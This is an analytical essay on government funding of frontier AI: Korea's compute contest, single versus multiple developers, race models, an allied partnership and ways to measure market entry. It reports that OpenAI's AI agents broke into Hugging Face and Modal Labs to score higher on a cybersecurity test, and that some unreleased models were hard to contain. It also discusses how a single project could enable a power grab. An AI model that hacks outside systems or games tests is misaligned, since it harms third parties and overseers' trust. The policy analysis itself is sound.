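A small allocation can still produce a good model. The Chinese developer DeepSeek reported using about 2.8 million hours on Nvidia's H800 chips for the final training of its V3 model, which came close to the best American models at the end of 2024. A team in the Korean contest gets 4.4 million hours on faster chips every six months. DeepSeek also had its own machines and years of earlier experiments, but the comparison suggests that the contest's allocation was enough for a model about as good as the leaders' had been a year or two earlier, which is consistent with Motif's result.

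Unlike the others, the proposed Korean project would have processors that could match the assumed 2026 run in under six months, though not until 2027 at the earliest. The leading developers' spending on computing is growing three- or fourfold a year, so by then they would have moved on to larger runs. Even with equal private money, the project's $7 billion is about a seventh of what OpenAI has committed to spend on computing in 2026 alone.

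### What a government gets for the money

Research access is the easiest benefit to defend. A university group that wants to study how large models fail, or test a new training method, may need a few hundred processors for a month but have no commercial case to offer investors. Public machines meet that need at modest cost. They may also help market entry later, because people who have trained large models can leave to start companies.

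A longer-term argument for this support is that it builds domestic capacity. A country whose engineers have built a model from scratch can adapt one to its own language and laws, and can judge foreign products better. Korea now has several teams with that experience, including those that lost the contest. The schemes in Japan and India have had a similar effect on a smaller scale. A country can gain this capacity without building a frontier model, as long as the engineers stay.

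A domestic model may also improve a government's bargaining position with foreign suppliers, as a second engine maker did for the US Air Force. The export restrictions that shut down two Anthropic models in June 2026 showed the risk of depending on one foreign source. But a government can credibly threaten to switch only if the alternative is good enough to use. Chinese open-weight models offer a free alternative, so a Korean or Indian model adds bargaining power mainly for work that a government would not trust to Chinese software.

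The schemes are too small if their purpose is to create frontier developers, because most give a firm between 1/300 and 1/10 of the compute needed for one leading training run. The same allocation may be ample for a specialised model in medicine or a less widely spoken language.

Governments also tend to favour national champions, large domestic companies that officials expect to represent the country. Two of the three teams left in Korea's contest belong to big corporate groups. Whether this happens depends largely on how a programme is designed. India gave its first large block of processors to a start-up, and many of GENIAC's recipients are young firms. Requirements to match public funding and points for existing customers favour established companies.

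Much of the money leaves the country. Processors account for 83% of the proposed Korean investment, and Nvidia gets paid whichever team wins. Some of the money returns to Korea because Samsung and SK Hynix make memory chips for AI processors, but few other countries have such suppliers. A government could require recipients to use domestic processors instead. That would support a local chip start-up but put the AI start-ups at a disadvantage, because they would have to adapt their software to less familiar hardware while competing with firms that don't have to.

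A cheaper way to help newcomers would be to keep supporting firms after they are eliminated. Bae has said that, now that processors are less scarce, the government should focus less on which firms to drop and more on developing more of them. Letting Motif keep 250 B200 processors for another six months would have cost about 10 billion won, or 0.2% of the proposed frontier investment.

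## Weighing one frontier project against several

A government that buys fighter engines or memory chips usually gains when a new supplier appears. The benefit of a new frontier AI developer is less clear, because one badly built or stolen model could harm people far beyond the developer's customers. A funder should therefore ask whether it wants more frontier developers before funding them.

Most public programmes don't raise the question of whether to have one frontier project or several. Neither Smack Technologies' sales to the military nor the Korean contest increased the number of firms building the most capable models. But a programme as large as Korea's proposed frontier project might increase it, and so might a policy that steers large numbers of chips or power connections to newcomers.

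### Why fewer developers might be safer

A developer only slightly ahead of its rivals may cut its safety tests short for fear of losing the lead. Some people at the leading companies share this worry. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes how OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face and Modal Labs, two companies that serve AI developers, to score higher on a cybersecurity test. OpenAI paused its model training, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, later said the industry might have to pace AI development. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) describes similar but less severe incidents across the industry, including at Anthropic, which Amodei runs.

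More developers also mean more chances of an accident, even if none of them races. Suppose each has a 2% chance a year of an accident that nobody can contain, and the risks are independent. The chance of at least one such accident in a year is then about 8% with four developers and about 18% with ten.

Every developer with a leading model also has to guard it. According to Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024), no AI company in 2024 had security good enough to stop criminal gangs or its own insiders from stealing a model, let alone a foreign intelligence service. A single project would mean fewer security systems that could fail. It could also pool the safety research that rivals now duplicate or keep from each other.

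### Why more developers might be safer

If AI learns to do most of the work of improving itself, a project with a lead of a few months could get so far ahead that nobody could stop it from doing what it liked. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* considers whether the first project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at almost all intellectual work, could become a world government in practice. The essay treats this outcome as one possibility among several, and the outcome depends on extremely fast progress. Anyone who finds it plausible has a strong reason to want several developers of similar strength, since each could resist the others.

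Rivals also have the expertise to find faults in each other's models and a commercial reason to publicise them. A sole developer would mostly check its own models, and a flaw it missed would reach every user, much as a fault in the F-35's only engine could ground the whole fleet.

Governments would also depend on that one developer. The Department of Defense could largely replace Claude only because other companies had comparable models. *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem* (Toh and Mullins, 2026) gives an older example. In 2018 Google withdrew from Project Maven, the military's main AI programme, after thousands of its employees protested, and Palantir quickly took over. If Google had been the only developer, its refusal might have stopped the work. If the government had also controlled Google, the company might have been unable to refuse, which some people would consider worse.

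### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) makes a mathematical case for fewer developers. In its model, n teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability c between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

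A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI succeeds and 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival's AI succeeds, it gets 1 − e, where e is its enmity towards rivals. At e = 0 the team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster. The parameter µ sets how much capability matters compared with cutting corners. When µ is low, a weak team can win by being reckless.

Take two teams with e = 1 and µ = 1, and suppose that neither knows how capable anyone is, including itself. If both choose the same safety level, each wins half the time. One team then considers lowering its safety by 0.01:

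- Its chance of winning rises by 0.01. A win is worth s, so it gains 0.01 × s.
- It would have won half the time anyway, and those wins are now 0.01 more likely to end in disaster, so it loses 0.005.

At a safety level of 0.8 the gain is 0.008, so the cut is worth making. The other team reasons the same way, and both keep cutting until the safety level reaches 0.5, where the gain equals the loss. The chance of disaster is then 50%, and each team's expected payoff is 0.25, compared with 0.5 if both had taken full precautions.

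More generally, each team chooses a safety level of s = µ/(en), where n is the number of teams and e is their enmity, or complete safety if µ is at least en. Safety therefore falls as n or e rises.

Information makes things worse in this example. A team that knows only its own capability sets its safety at half that capability, so weak teams gamble the most. If everyone knows everyone's capability, the leader can afford only as much safety as its lead over the other team. Either way, the risk rises to 67%. The general formulas for the risk of disaster are:

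- nobody knows any team's capability: 1 − µ/(en), for µ below en;
- each team knows only its own: 1 − nµ/[(n + 1)(en − e + 1)], for µ below en − e + 1;
- every team knows them all: 1 − µ/[e(n + 1)], for µ below e.

Above those limits, the risk is zero in the first case and keeps falling towards zero in the other two. The table shows some results.

| Teams | Enmity (e) | Importance of capability (µ) | Nobody knows | Each knows its own | Everyone knows all |
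|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 1 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | 0% | 15% | 30% |

Adding teams usually raises the risk, but not always. If each team knows only its own capability, e is 0.5 and µ is 4, the risk falls from 4.7% with two teams to 4.0% with five. Only weak teams take risks in that case, and a weak team is less likely to beat four rivals than one.

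The model assumes that a single project would be safe. In the model, precautions only slow a team down, so a team with no rivals would choose complete safety. A real project might hurry to meet a president's deadline or to stay ahead of a foreign rival, and it could make mistakes even if it took its time. The model also counts only accidents as disasters. A winner that used its AI to seize power would count as a success, so the model leaves out the main argument for having several developers.

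Another important assumption is that the race has one winner and ends there. OpenAI and Anthropic both had large revenues in 2026, although only one company can have the best model at a time. Coming second is evidently bearable, which suggests that enmity is well below 1, at least among companies. Lowering enmity can reduce the risk as much as removing a team does. Armstrong and colleagues recommend building trust and sharing technology as well as merging teams. A public buyer could also lower enmity by splitting its orders so that the runner-up still gets some work.

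### A US-led allied partnership

Some people want the state to take over frontier AI. Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, calls AI a weapon of mass destruction that society can't leave to oligarchs. R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) replies that every major technological revolution has brought similar calls for central control. Belfield considers nationalisation very unlikely, partly because buying the companies at market value would cost trillions of dollars. Belfield instead explores a five-phase partnership between the US government, allied democracies and leading AI and chip companies.

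| Phase | What would happen |
|---|---|
| 1. Agreement | Governments settle the funding, partners and location, and commit to buying the next generation of AI chips |
| 2. Pilot | The partnership trains a frontier model, tests it throughout and gives the participants access |
| 3. Growth | If the pilot succeeds, it buys newer chips and trains a larger model, with a fresh decision at each step |
| 4. Absorbing other projects | Chipmakers sell their best chips first, and perhaps only, to the partnership for a set period |
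| 5. Agreements with adversaries | The partnership becomes the main place for monitoring frontier AI, as in arms control |

The allies would share the cost and contribute resources that the United States lacks, such as Taiwan's chip factories. Washington would probably make the main decisions but would struggle to keep a training run secret from so many partners. Belfield thinks this could make a surprise move less likely and reassure countries such as China.

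Belfield ranks the partnership against private companies and a purely American project on seven criteria. The partnership comes first on five (legitimacy, safety, avoiding a race, peacefulness and resistance to misuse), second on security and last on feasibility. These rankings are Belfield's judgement and are not based on data. Belfield's main model is the F-35 programme, in which allies share costs and production, but Belfield admits that the programme is notorious for delays and overruns.

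The fourth phase would largely close the frontier to new firms. Belfield would not ban private training runs, but a company that stayed outside the partnership would get the best chips late or not at all. It could still build smaller models. Licensed firms in each country could adapt the partnership's models and sell access to them, so newcomers could enter the market for applications. The government's postwar nuclear monopoly put companies in a similar position.

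Belfield acknowledges that this phase would concentrate power, reducing the number of frontier projects "from perhaps four projects to perhaps one". If the four were equal in size, the Herfindahl index would rise from 2,500 to the maximum of 10,000. Belfield also expects more bureaucracy and less variety in how developers train models, and says Congress and the courts would need strong oversight powers.

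Belfield argues in defence that rising costs are already concentrating the industry. That was a reasonable expectation in 2024. Higher costs have kept small firms out, but OpenAI, Google, xAI and Anthropic were all still building leading models two years later.

The allies' main check on Washington would be the threat to leave. That threat would probably be strongest at the start, before they had delivered the chips and helped to build data centres on American soil. Belfield also relies heavily on comparisons with nuclear regulation. Gibbons (2026) argues in *The Manhattan Project Mindset* that such comparisons are misdirecting AI policy.

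### Hadshar and Davidson on a single Western project

Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), by Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson, concludes that it is very unclear whether centralising Western AGI development would help. Their tentative best guess is that the harm from concentrated power would outweigh the benefits.

A single project would probably reduce racing between Western companies. But teams inside the project could still compete, and regulation could restrain separate companies. Competition can also improve safety if customers want safer products and can recognise them.

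A single project could either ease or intensify the race with China. Combining Western chips might produce a larger lead, which would give the project time to slow down later. But China might respond by combining its own resources, and a project that politicians had justified as a way to beat China would be hard to pause.

Forethought is also less sure than Belfield that one project would be more secure. A single project would have fewer security systems to protect and more money to do it, but it would be a more valuable target. If it were large enough, it could also have more staff and buildings to guard than several small projects.

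Hadshar and Davidson point out that a single project would have no commercial need to sell its best AI widely, so fewer outsiders would have the skills to notice if someone had secretly built a model to serve a small group. That could make a coup easier. The government could add checks and require the project to share access, but it could also drop that requirement later, whereas competition forces companies to sell.

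Belfield and Forethought disagree partly because they are considering different alternatives. Belfield compares the partnership with companies under heavy commercial pressure, while Forethought's Hadshar and Davidson think the government could regulate several companies fairly well. The United States in late 2026 was closer to Belfield's assumption. In September six AI companies signed a White House accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight, but it was voluntary (Mascellino 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as inviting the companies to police themselves.

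### Evidence from 2026

Military dependence on AI developers is a real problem, but having more developers would only partly solve it. Toh and Mullins argue that the US military mostly rents AI, so it has limited ability to inspect or control the models and data behind life-and-death decisions. Palantir owns the Maven Smart System even though taxpayers paid for its development. An agency that rents from four developers instead of one can switch between them, but it still can't see how their models work. Toh and Mullins therefore want the government to rebuild its own expertise and control over data, which it could do with one developer or several.

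Their essay doesn't establish how severe the dependence is now. It says the military is still struggling to remove Claude, but its two sources for this are news reports from March, before most of the classified work had moved to other models.

Another kind of concentration is harder to see because it lies in unreleased models. In November, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that Anthropic and OpenAI both held models far more powerful than their public ones, and that these models had been hard to contain or control in internal tests. If so, counting suppliers or comparing public products understates how far ahead the leaders are, and rivals can't check models they have never used.

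The same report is evidence against the simplest picture of a race, because the companies were holding back models they could presumably have sold. But it relied partly on insiders and did not show how large the gap was or whether other developers had similar models. It also can't show that a single project would be more careful, and such a project might well be more secretive.

Anthropic's decision to delay a training run is more direct evidence about racing. On 30 November Amodei announced that the company had postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to allow time to improve security and alignment (how reliably the model does what its developers intend). The company also moved more than 100 technical staff to safety projects, according to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026).

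*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Six weeks is half of a three-month lead, so the pause suggests that a developer in a close race can choose to slow down. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician quoted in Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*, had doubted that Anthropic really wanted to slow down.

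The cost to Anthropic may have been modest, though. Its shares rose about 8% in early trading after the announcement, according to *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026), although Amodei announced other measures at the same time. Nobody yet knows whether the extra weeks will make the model safer or whether rivals will use them to catch up. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, had told Fortune in September that temporary slowdowns were a good first step, but the industry needed predictable pacing that outsiders could verify.

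### Designs between one project and an open race

A government can start with several developers under common rules and merge them later if the rules fail. Splitting up a single project that held decisive power would be much harder, and might need the project's consent. This is a good reason to try the intermediate designs first, unless a serious accident seems so likely that there isn't time to test them.

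Security rules that apply to every frontier developer are the easiest to justify. The strictest standards would mean intrusive vetting of staff, windowless offices and a ban on personal devices at work. Belfield expects these measures to slow research and put off recruits, so no company wants to adopt them alone. A common rule would remove that disadvantage.

The rule could still keep newcomers out. If compliance cost $300 million a year, it would add less than 1% to OpenAI's computing bill but would exceed what either MiniMax or Z.ai spent on R&D computing in the year Denain and Wu examined. A threshold can spare firms far from the frontier. Belfield describes one of 10^26 calculations per training run, which regulators would raise over time. It would exempt a Korean contest team but not a $300 million run. A government could also rent space in a secure public data centre to firms approaching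 the threshold.

Shared evaluation has begun, but not in a form that helps newcomers. In May 2026 the US government signed agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). In August the White House presented a voluntary framework for reviewing models before release but refused to publish it. Only selected companies know the details, according to Forlini's *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026). Nolan (2026) found that smaller developers were unhappy about the secrecy. If government buyers come to expect this review, a start-up will have to prepare for it without seeing the standards. Officials could publish the standards and keep only the test questions secret.

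Amodei also wants every frontier developer to admit independent evaluators with the same access as employees, much as some banks have government supervisors working inside them. Anthropic has started doing this. Evaluators could let each company know that its rivals are taking precautions, which companies in the race model have no way of knowing. In the same model, telling companies how close their rivals are could increase the pressure to race, so it may be better for evaluators to tell them about precautions and keep progress confidential.

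*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes a proposed law that includes a speed limit on using AI to build better AI. Parekh reports that developers would wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model for this purpose, compared with the 14 days Anthropic has adopted voluntarily. A limit that applied only to the most capable models could help newcomers by giving them time to catch up. But the leading companies are helping to write the rules. According to *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026), OpenAI published its own plan for federal oversight in June. Lawmakers should check whether any such plan would cost small developers proportionately more.

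Hadshar and Davidson suggest a more centralised compromise, in which one project does only the initial training and safety testing, then shares models close to the frontier with several companies, which adapt them and compete to sell them. They also suggest keeping developers separate but requiring the leader to sell models trained with a tenth of the effective computing used for its best one. At the rate leaders' spending on computing has grown recently, a tenfold gap is about two years, and less once better methods are counted. A newcomer could then start from the leader's earlier work, as with AT&T's transistor licences.

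A government can attach security and evaluation conditions to its funding, but these bind only the firms that need the money. Anthropic, for example, could afford to give up its military work rather than accept the Pentagon's terms. A start-up that depends on public computing time would have to accept the government's conditions. Conditions attached only to grants could therefore burden new developers while leaving the most powerful ones exempt.

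Belfield proposes making access to large numbers of advanced chips conditional on oversight, which would apply to both groups. The government could then use its grants to pay for newcomers' security and testing, including hosting evaluators.

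## Checking whether a programme changed entry

Suppose a government pays for newcomers' security and testing, and over the next three years the number of frontier AI developers rises from four to six. The two newcomers may have entered because of the money, or they may have had enough private backing to enter anyway. To tell the difference, an evaluator has to estimate what would have happened without the programme. This is much easier if officials plan for it before the first award, for example by arranging to keep the scores of losing applicants.

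Whether a programme changed entry also depends on which market is measured. The Department of Defense's AI agreements of 2026 gave it more suppliers for classified work but added no developers at the frontier. A sensible measure of entry to government supply is a firm's first paid order from outside the programme, above some minimum value. The award itself shouldn't count, since the programme grants it. For frontier development, an evaluator could check whether a firm has released a model as good as the best of six months earlier, and whether it can still do so two years later. Officials should define these measures in advance, because an agency that chooses one after seeing the results can nearly always find one that went up.

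### What a count of federal AI contracts shows

*Where does federal AI spending stand in 2026?*, an analysis for the Brookings Institution by Denford, Dawson and Desouza (2026), covers 1,743 US federal contracts that took effect between September 2023 and March 2026. The contracts had a potential value of $91.8 billion, 98.9% of it from the Department of Defense. About 87% of the firms held only one or two contracts, while large vendors held most of the value. *Federal AI Spending in 2026* (Dawson, Denford and Desouza, 2026) lists Palantir, MITRE, ECS Federal, Booz Allen Hamilton and SAIC among the leading vendors.

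Denford and colleagues regard the many small suppliers as a sign of a healthy, still evolving market. They may be right, but the figures don't show how many of these suppliers were new. A firm with one contract might have just started selling to the government, or it might be a long-time contractor that won one job with "AI" in the description. Agencies set aside about 34% of the contracts for small businesses, but small businesses aren't necessarily new to government work.

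Potential value is the most the government could spend if it placed every order the contracts allow. The government had obligated, or legally committed, $7.2 billion, about 8% of the potential total. Most of the potential value is in contracts that set the price separately for each order, so a firm can hold a very large contract and earn little from it. A single contract's ceiling can also distort the total. The Army's Palantir agreement, worth up to $10 billion, equals 11% of it. Obligated money is a better guide to whether a newcomer can pay its staff, although it understates the value of recent contracts.

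Denford and colleagues found the contracts by searching their descriptions for "artificial intelligence" or "AI". This method misses AI that an agency buys as part of something else, such as the navigation software in a drone. It also includes contracts in which AI plays a minor part. Officials and vendors have more reason to mention AI when it is fashionable, so some of the growth from 489 contracts in the previous batch to 1,743 in this one could reflect a change in wording. An evaluator could test this by reading a random sample of contracts with and without the term and counting how many were misclassified in each group.

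The batches also cover different lengths of time, about 20 months for the earlier one and 30 for the later, so the nearly elevenfold rise in obligations is only about sevenfold per month. The contract counts need checking too, because the analysis lists 657 Department of Defense contracts in the earlier batch, which contains only 489 contracts in total. The 657 may be a running total, but then the 1,319 reported for 2026 may not be comparable.

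### Why the number of suppliers misleads

The Herfindahl index shows what a count of suppliers leaves out. If 100 firms each hold 1% of the contract value, the index is 100 × 1² = 100. If five firms hold 18% each and the other 95 share the remaining 10% equally, it is

5 × 18² + 95 × (10/95)² ≈ 1,621

Both markets have 100 suppliers, but the second is about as concentrated as a market with six equal firms. If another 100 small firms joined the second market and the 195 small firms shared the same 10%, the number of suppliers would double, but the index would still round to 1,621.

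The index ignores who the firms are. If five newcomers took over the five leaders' shares, it would not change. An evaluator should therefore also calculate the share of the money that goes to firms that had never sold to the agency before the programme. If 30 of the 95 small firms were new, newcomers would make up 30% of the suppliers but receive only about 3% of the money.

### Finding a fair comparison

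Firms that sell to governments are usually larger and older than those that don't. In Italy, suppliers had 47 workers on average, compared with nine at other firms (Cappelletti and Giuffrida, 2021, *Procuring Survival*). In Spain, Moral-Benito and Pijoan-Mas (2022) also found signs that large firms self-select into public procurement. Larger, older firms tend to last longer anyway, so simply comparing suppliers with other firms would overstate the contracts' effect on survival.

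To avoid this, Cappelletti and Giuffrida compared the winners of Italian construction auctions from 2012 to 2017 with the firms that narrowly came second or third, a method similar to the Air Force study's. The two groups had been similar in size, age, productivity and debt before the auction. Winning a contract reduced a firm's chance of leaving the market within 36 months from 3.9% to 1.2%, even though the typical contract lasted only about eight months.

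The firms that won contracts did not become more productive, and they came to depend more on public customers. In the published version of their paper, Cappelletti, Giuffrida and Rovigatti (2024) conclude that the contracts replaced other earnings instead of making the firms bigger. Winning also made it easier for firms to borrow.

It is unclear what this result means for entry, because the winning firms were 18 years old on average. If public contracts keep established firms in business without making them better, they may leave less room for newcomers, but an evaluator who looked only at survival would count the contracts as a success.

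Winning government contracts in Norway had lasting benefits for start-ups but not for mature firms. *Do Temporary Demand Shocks Have Long-Term Effects for Startups?* (2023), by Hvide and Meling, compares start-ups that won procurement auctions with start-ups that narrowly lost. Several years after the work had ended, the winners had 20% higher sales and employment and were more profitable. An average across all winners, including mature firms, would have hidden much of this effect. According to an earlier summary by Hvide and Meling, the data cover more than 10,000 auctions by the Norwegian roads agency, and they concentrated on auctions decided on price alone, so officials' opinions of a firm could not affect the result. A typical contract took a year and provided about a quarter of a winning start-up's annual sales.

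These start-ups were already in business when they bid, so the study shows that a contract can help new firms survive and grow, but not that it leads more firms to enter. Road building is also much cheaper to enter than chipmaking or frontier AI, so the findings may not apply to those industries. Still, an agency that wants to attract newcomers should report results for young and old firms separately.

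### Looking for displaced firms

Comparing winners with near-losers can exaggerate a programme's effect if the winners take business from the losers. Suppose 20 narrow winners and 20 narrow losers all hope to sell to the same agency, which has money for eight further contracts. Without the programme, each group would have won four. With it, the winners get six and the losers two, so the award appears to raise a firm's chance of a contract by 20 percentage points. But the agency still has eight suppliers, and the programme has only changed which firms they are.

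This problem is probably smaller in the Air Force results, because firms in the open competitions offered many kinds of product to a very large department. It would be serious for a programme with a single buyer and a fixed budget.

Data on where the winners' staff came from can help show whether a programme changed entry. *Procuring Firm Growth* (Ferraz, Finan and Szerman, 2015) studied Brazilian federal contracts from 2004 to 2010 and found that winning at least one contract in a quarter raised a firm's growth by 2.2 percentage points in that quarter. Of the new hires, 93% had been unemployed or working in the informal sector, so the winners took few workers from other registered firms. A subsidised AI start-up would be more likely to hire its researchers from other developers, so its entry could weaken an existing firm.

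Studying whole industries captures some of this displacement, because an industry's total includes both one firm's gain and its rival's loss. Van Reenen and colleagues took this approach to defence research, relying on the fact that national defence budgets often change for military or political reasons unrelated to an industry's prospects. Private research spending rose across the affected industries, so the funded firms did not simply displace research elsewhere in their industry. But industry totals can't show how many firms did the extra research.

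### Wartime research and local industry

*America, Jump-Started* (Gross and Sampat, 2023) traces the effects of research funding by the US Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD) over decades. During the Second World War, OSRD signed more than 2,200 research contracts with companies and universities, worth over $9 billion in 2022 dollars. Gross and Sampat treated each technology in each county as a cluster and calculated the share of its patents from 1941 to 1948 that OSRD had funded. They then compared how patenting changed in clusters with high and low shares.

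The two groups had followed similar trends before the war. Afterwards, clusters with twice the OSRD share produced 20% more patents by 1960 and 30% more by 1970, relative to their earlier levels. Most of the increase came from companies and inventors that had not been OSRD contractors, so following only the contractors would have missed it. Firms patenting for the first time also contributed, but the estimated effect was about twice as large for firms that already had patents in the same county and field.

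OSRD gave 60% of its money to ten institutions (Gross and Sampat 2020, working paper). Yet patenting in the funded clusters later became less concentrated, mostly because the largest patent holder in each lost share. Narrow initial funding therefore doesn't rule out wide entry later, provided that people and knowledge can leave the first recipients.

An early evaluation can be wrong about whether an effect lasts. Electronics patenting in Middlesex County, Massachusetts, where MIT developed radar, rose nearly thirtyfold during the Second World War and then fell back, but in 1960 it was still ten times its prewar level. An evaluator in 1948 might have concluded that the effect had ended with the war. Waiting can also show that a benefit was temporary. In the Italian auctions, the effect on survival grew for three years and then began to shrink.

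A government funding frontier AI can't wait 15 years to decide whether to continue the programme, so it could set several evaluation dates in advance, such as one, three and ten years after the awards, and treat the early results as provisional.

The wartime study also leaves open whether the programme drew activity away from other places. The gains came entirely from counties that were already in the top 5% for patenting before the war. Patenting declined after the war in clusters with little OSRD funding, which suggests that some of the activity in the funded clusters had moved there and was not new.

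In 1980, counties where the Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD) had funded research in a branch of the electrical industry had about 90% more jobs in that branch than counties where it had not. Gross and Sampat acknowledge that they cannot separate new jobs from jobs that moved from other counties. Their data on new firms also cover only those that still existed in 1980, so they omit entrants that had failed by then.

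### Common errors and how to expose them

A programme that announces 100 awards may have added very few firms to the market. For example, the awards might have gone to 60 firms, of which 25 had never sold to the agency. Ten of those 25 might later have won an order outside the programme, but judging by similar applicants that lost, six would probably have done so anyway. The programme would then have added four suppliers, or fewer if they displaced others. The table gives the observation that would expose the error of counting awards as entrants, and does the same for three other errors.

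| Error | Why it misleads | What to look for |
|---|---|---|
| Counting awards as entry | Firms can win repeatedly, and some sell nothing outside the programme | Each winner's earlier sales to the agency and its first order from outside the programme |
| Choosing successes | SpaceX and Anduril are well known because they succeeded | The later record of every applicant in the same round, including losers and failed winners such as Rocketplane Kistler |
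| Ignoring acquisitions | A product can stay on sale after its maker has stopped being an independent competitor | Who owns each winner now, and whether the new owner already sold a rival product |
| Treating government suppliers as frontier developers | A supplier may sell software built on another company's model | Who trained the model, and how it compares with the best available |

Acquisitions are the hardest of these to judge. The Italian study treats a firm that disappears in a merger as missing from the data, not as an exit. That is reasonable for a study of business failure, but an evaluation of entry needs to keep tracking the firm under its new owner. The mergers of the 1990s often left the Department of Defense with the same weapons and fewer companies to choose from. Cohere's purchase of Aleph Alpha could instead increase competition if the combined company competes better with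 the leading developers than either did alone.

The prospect of being acquired can also encourage entry, since investors may back a start-up hoping that a larger company will buy it. An evaluator should therefore not count every acquisition as a failure. A more useful measure is how many independent companies could bid for the agency's next contract, compared with how many could have bid before the programme began.
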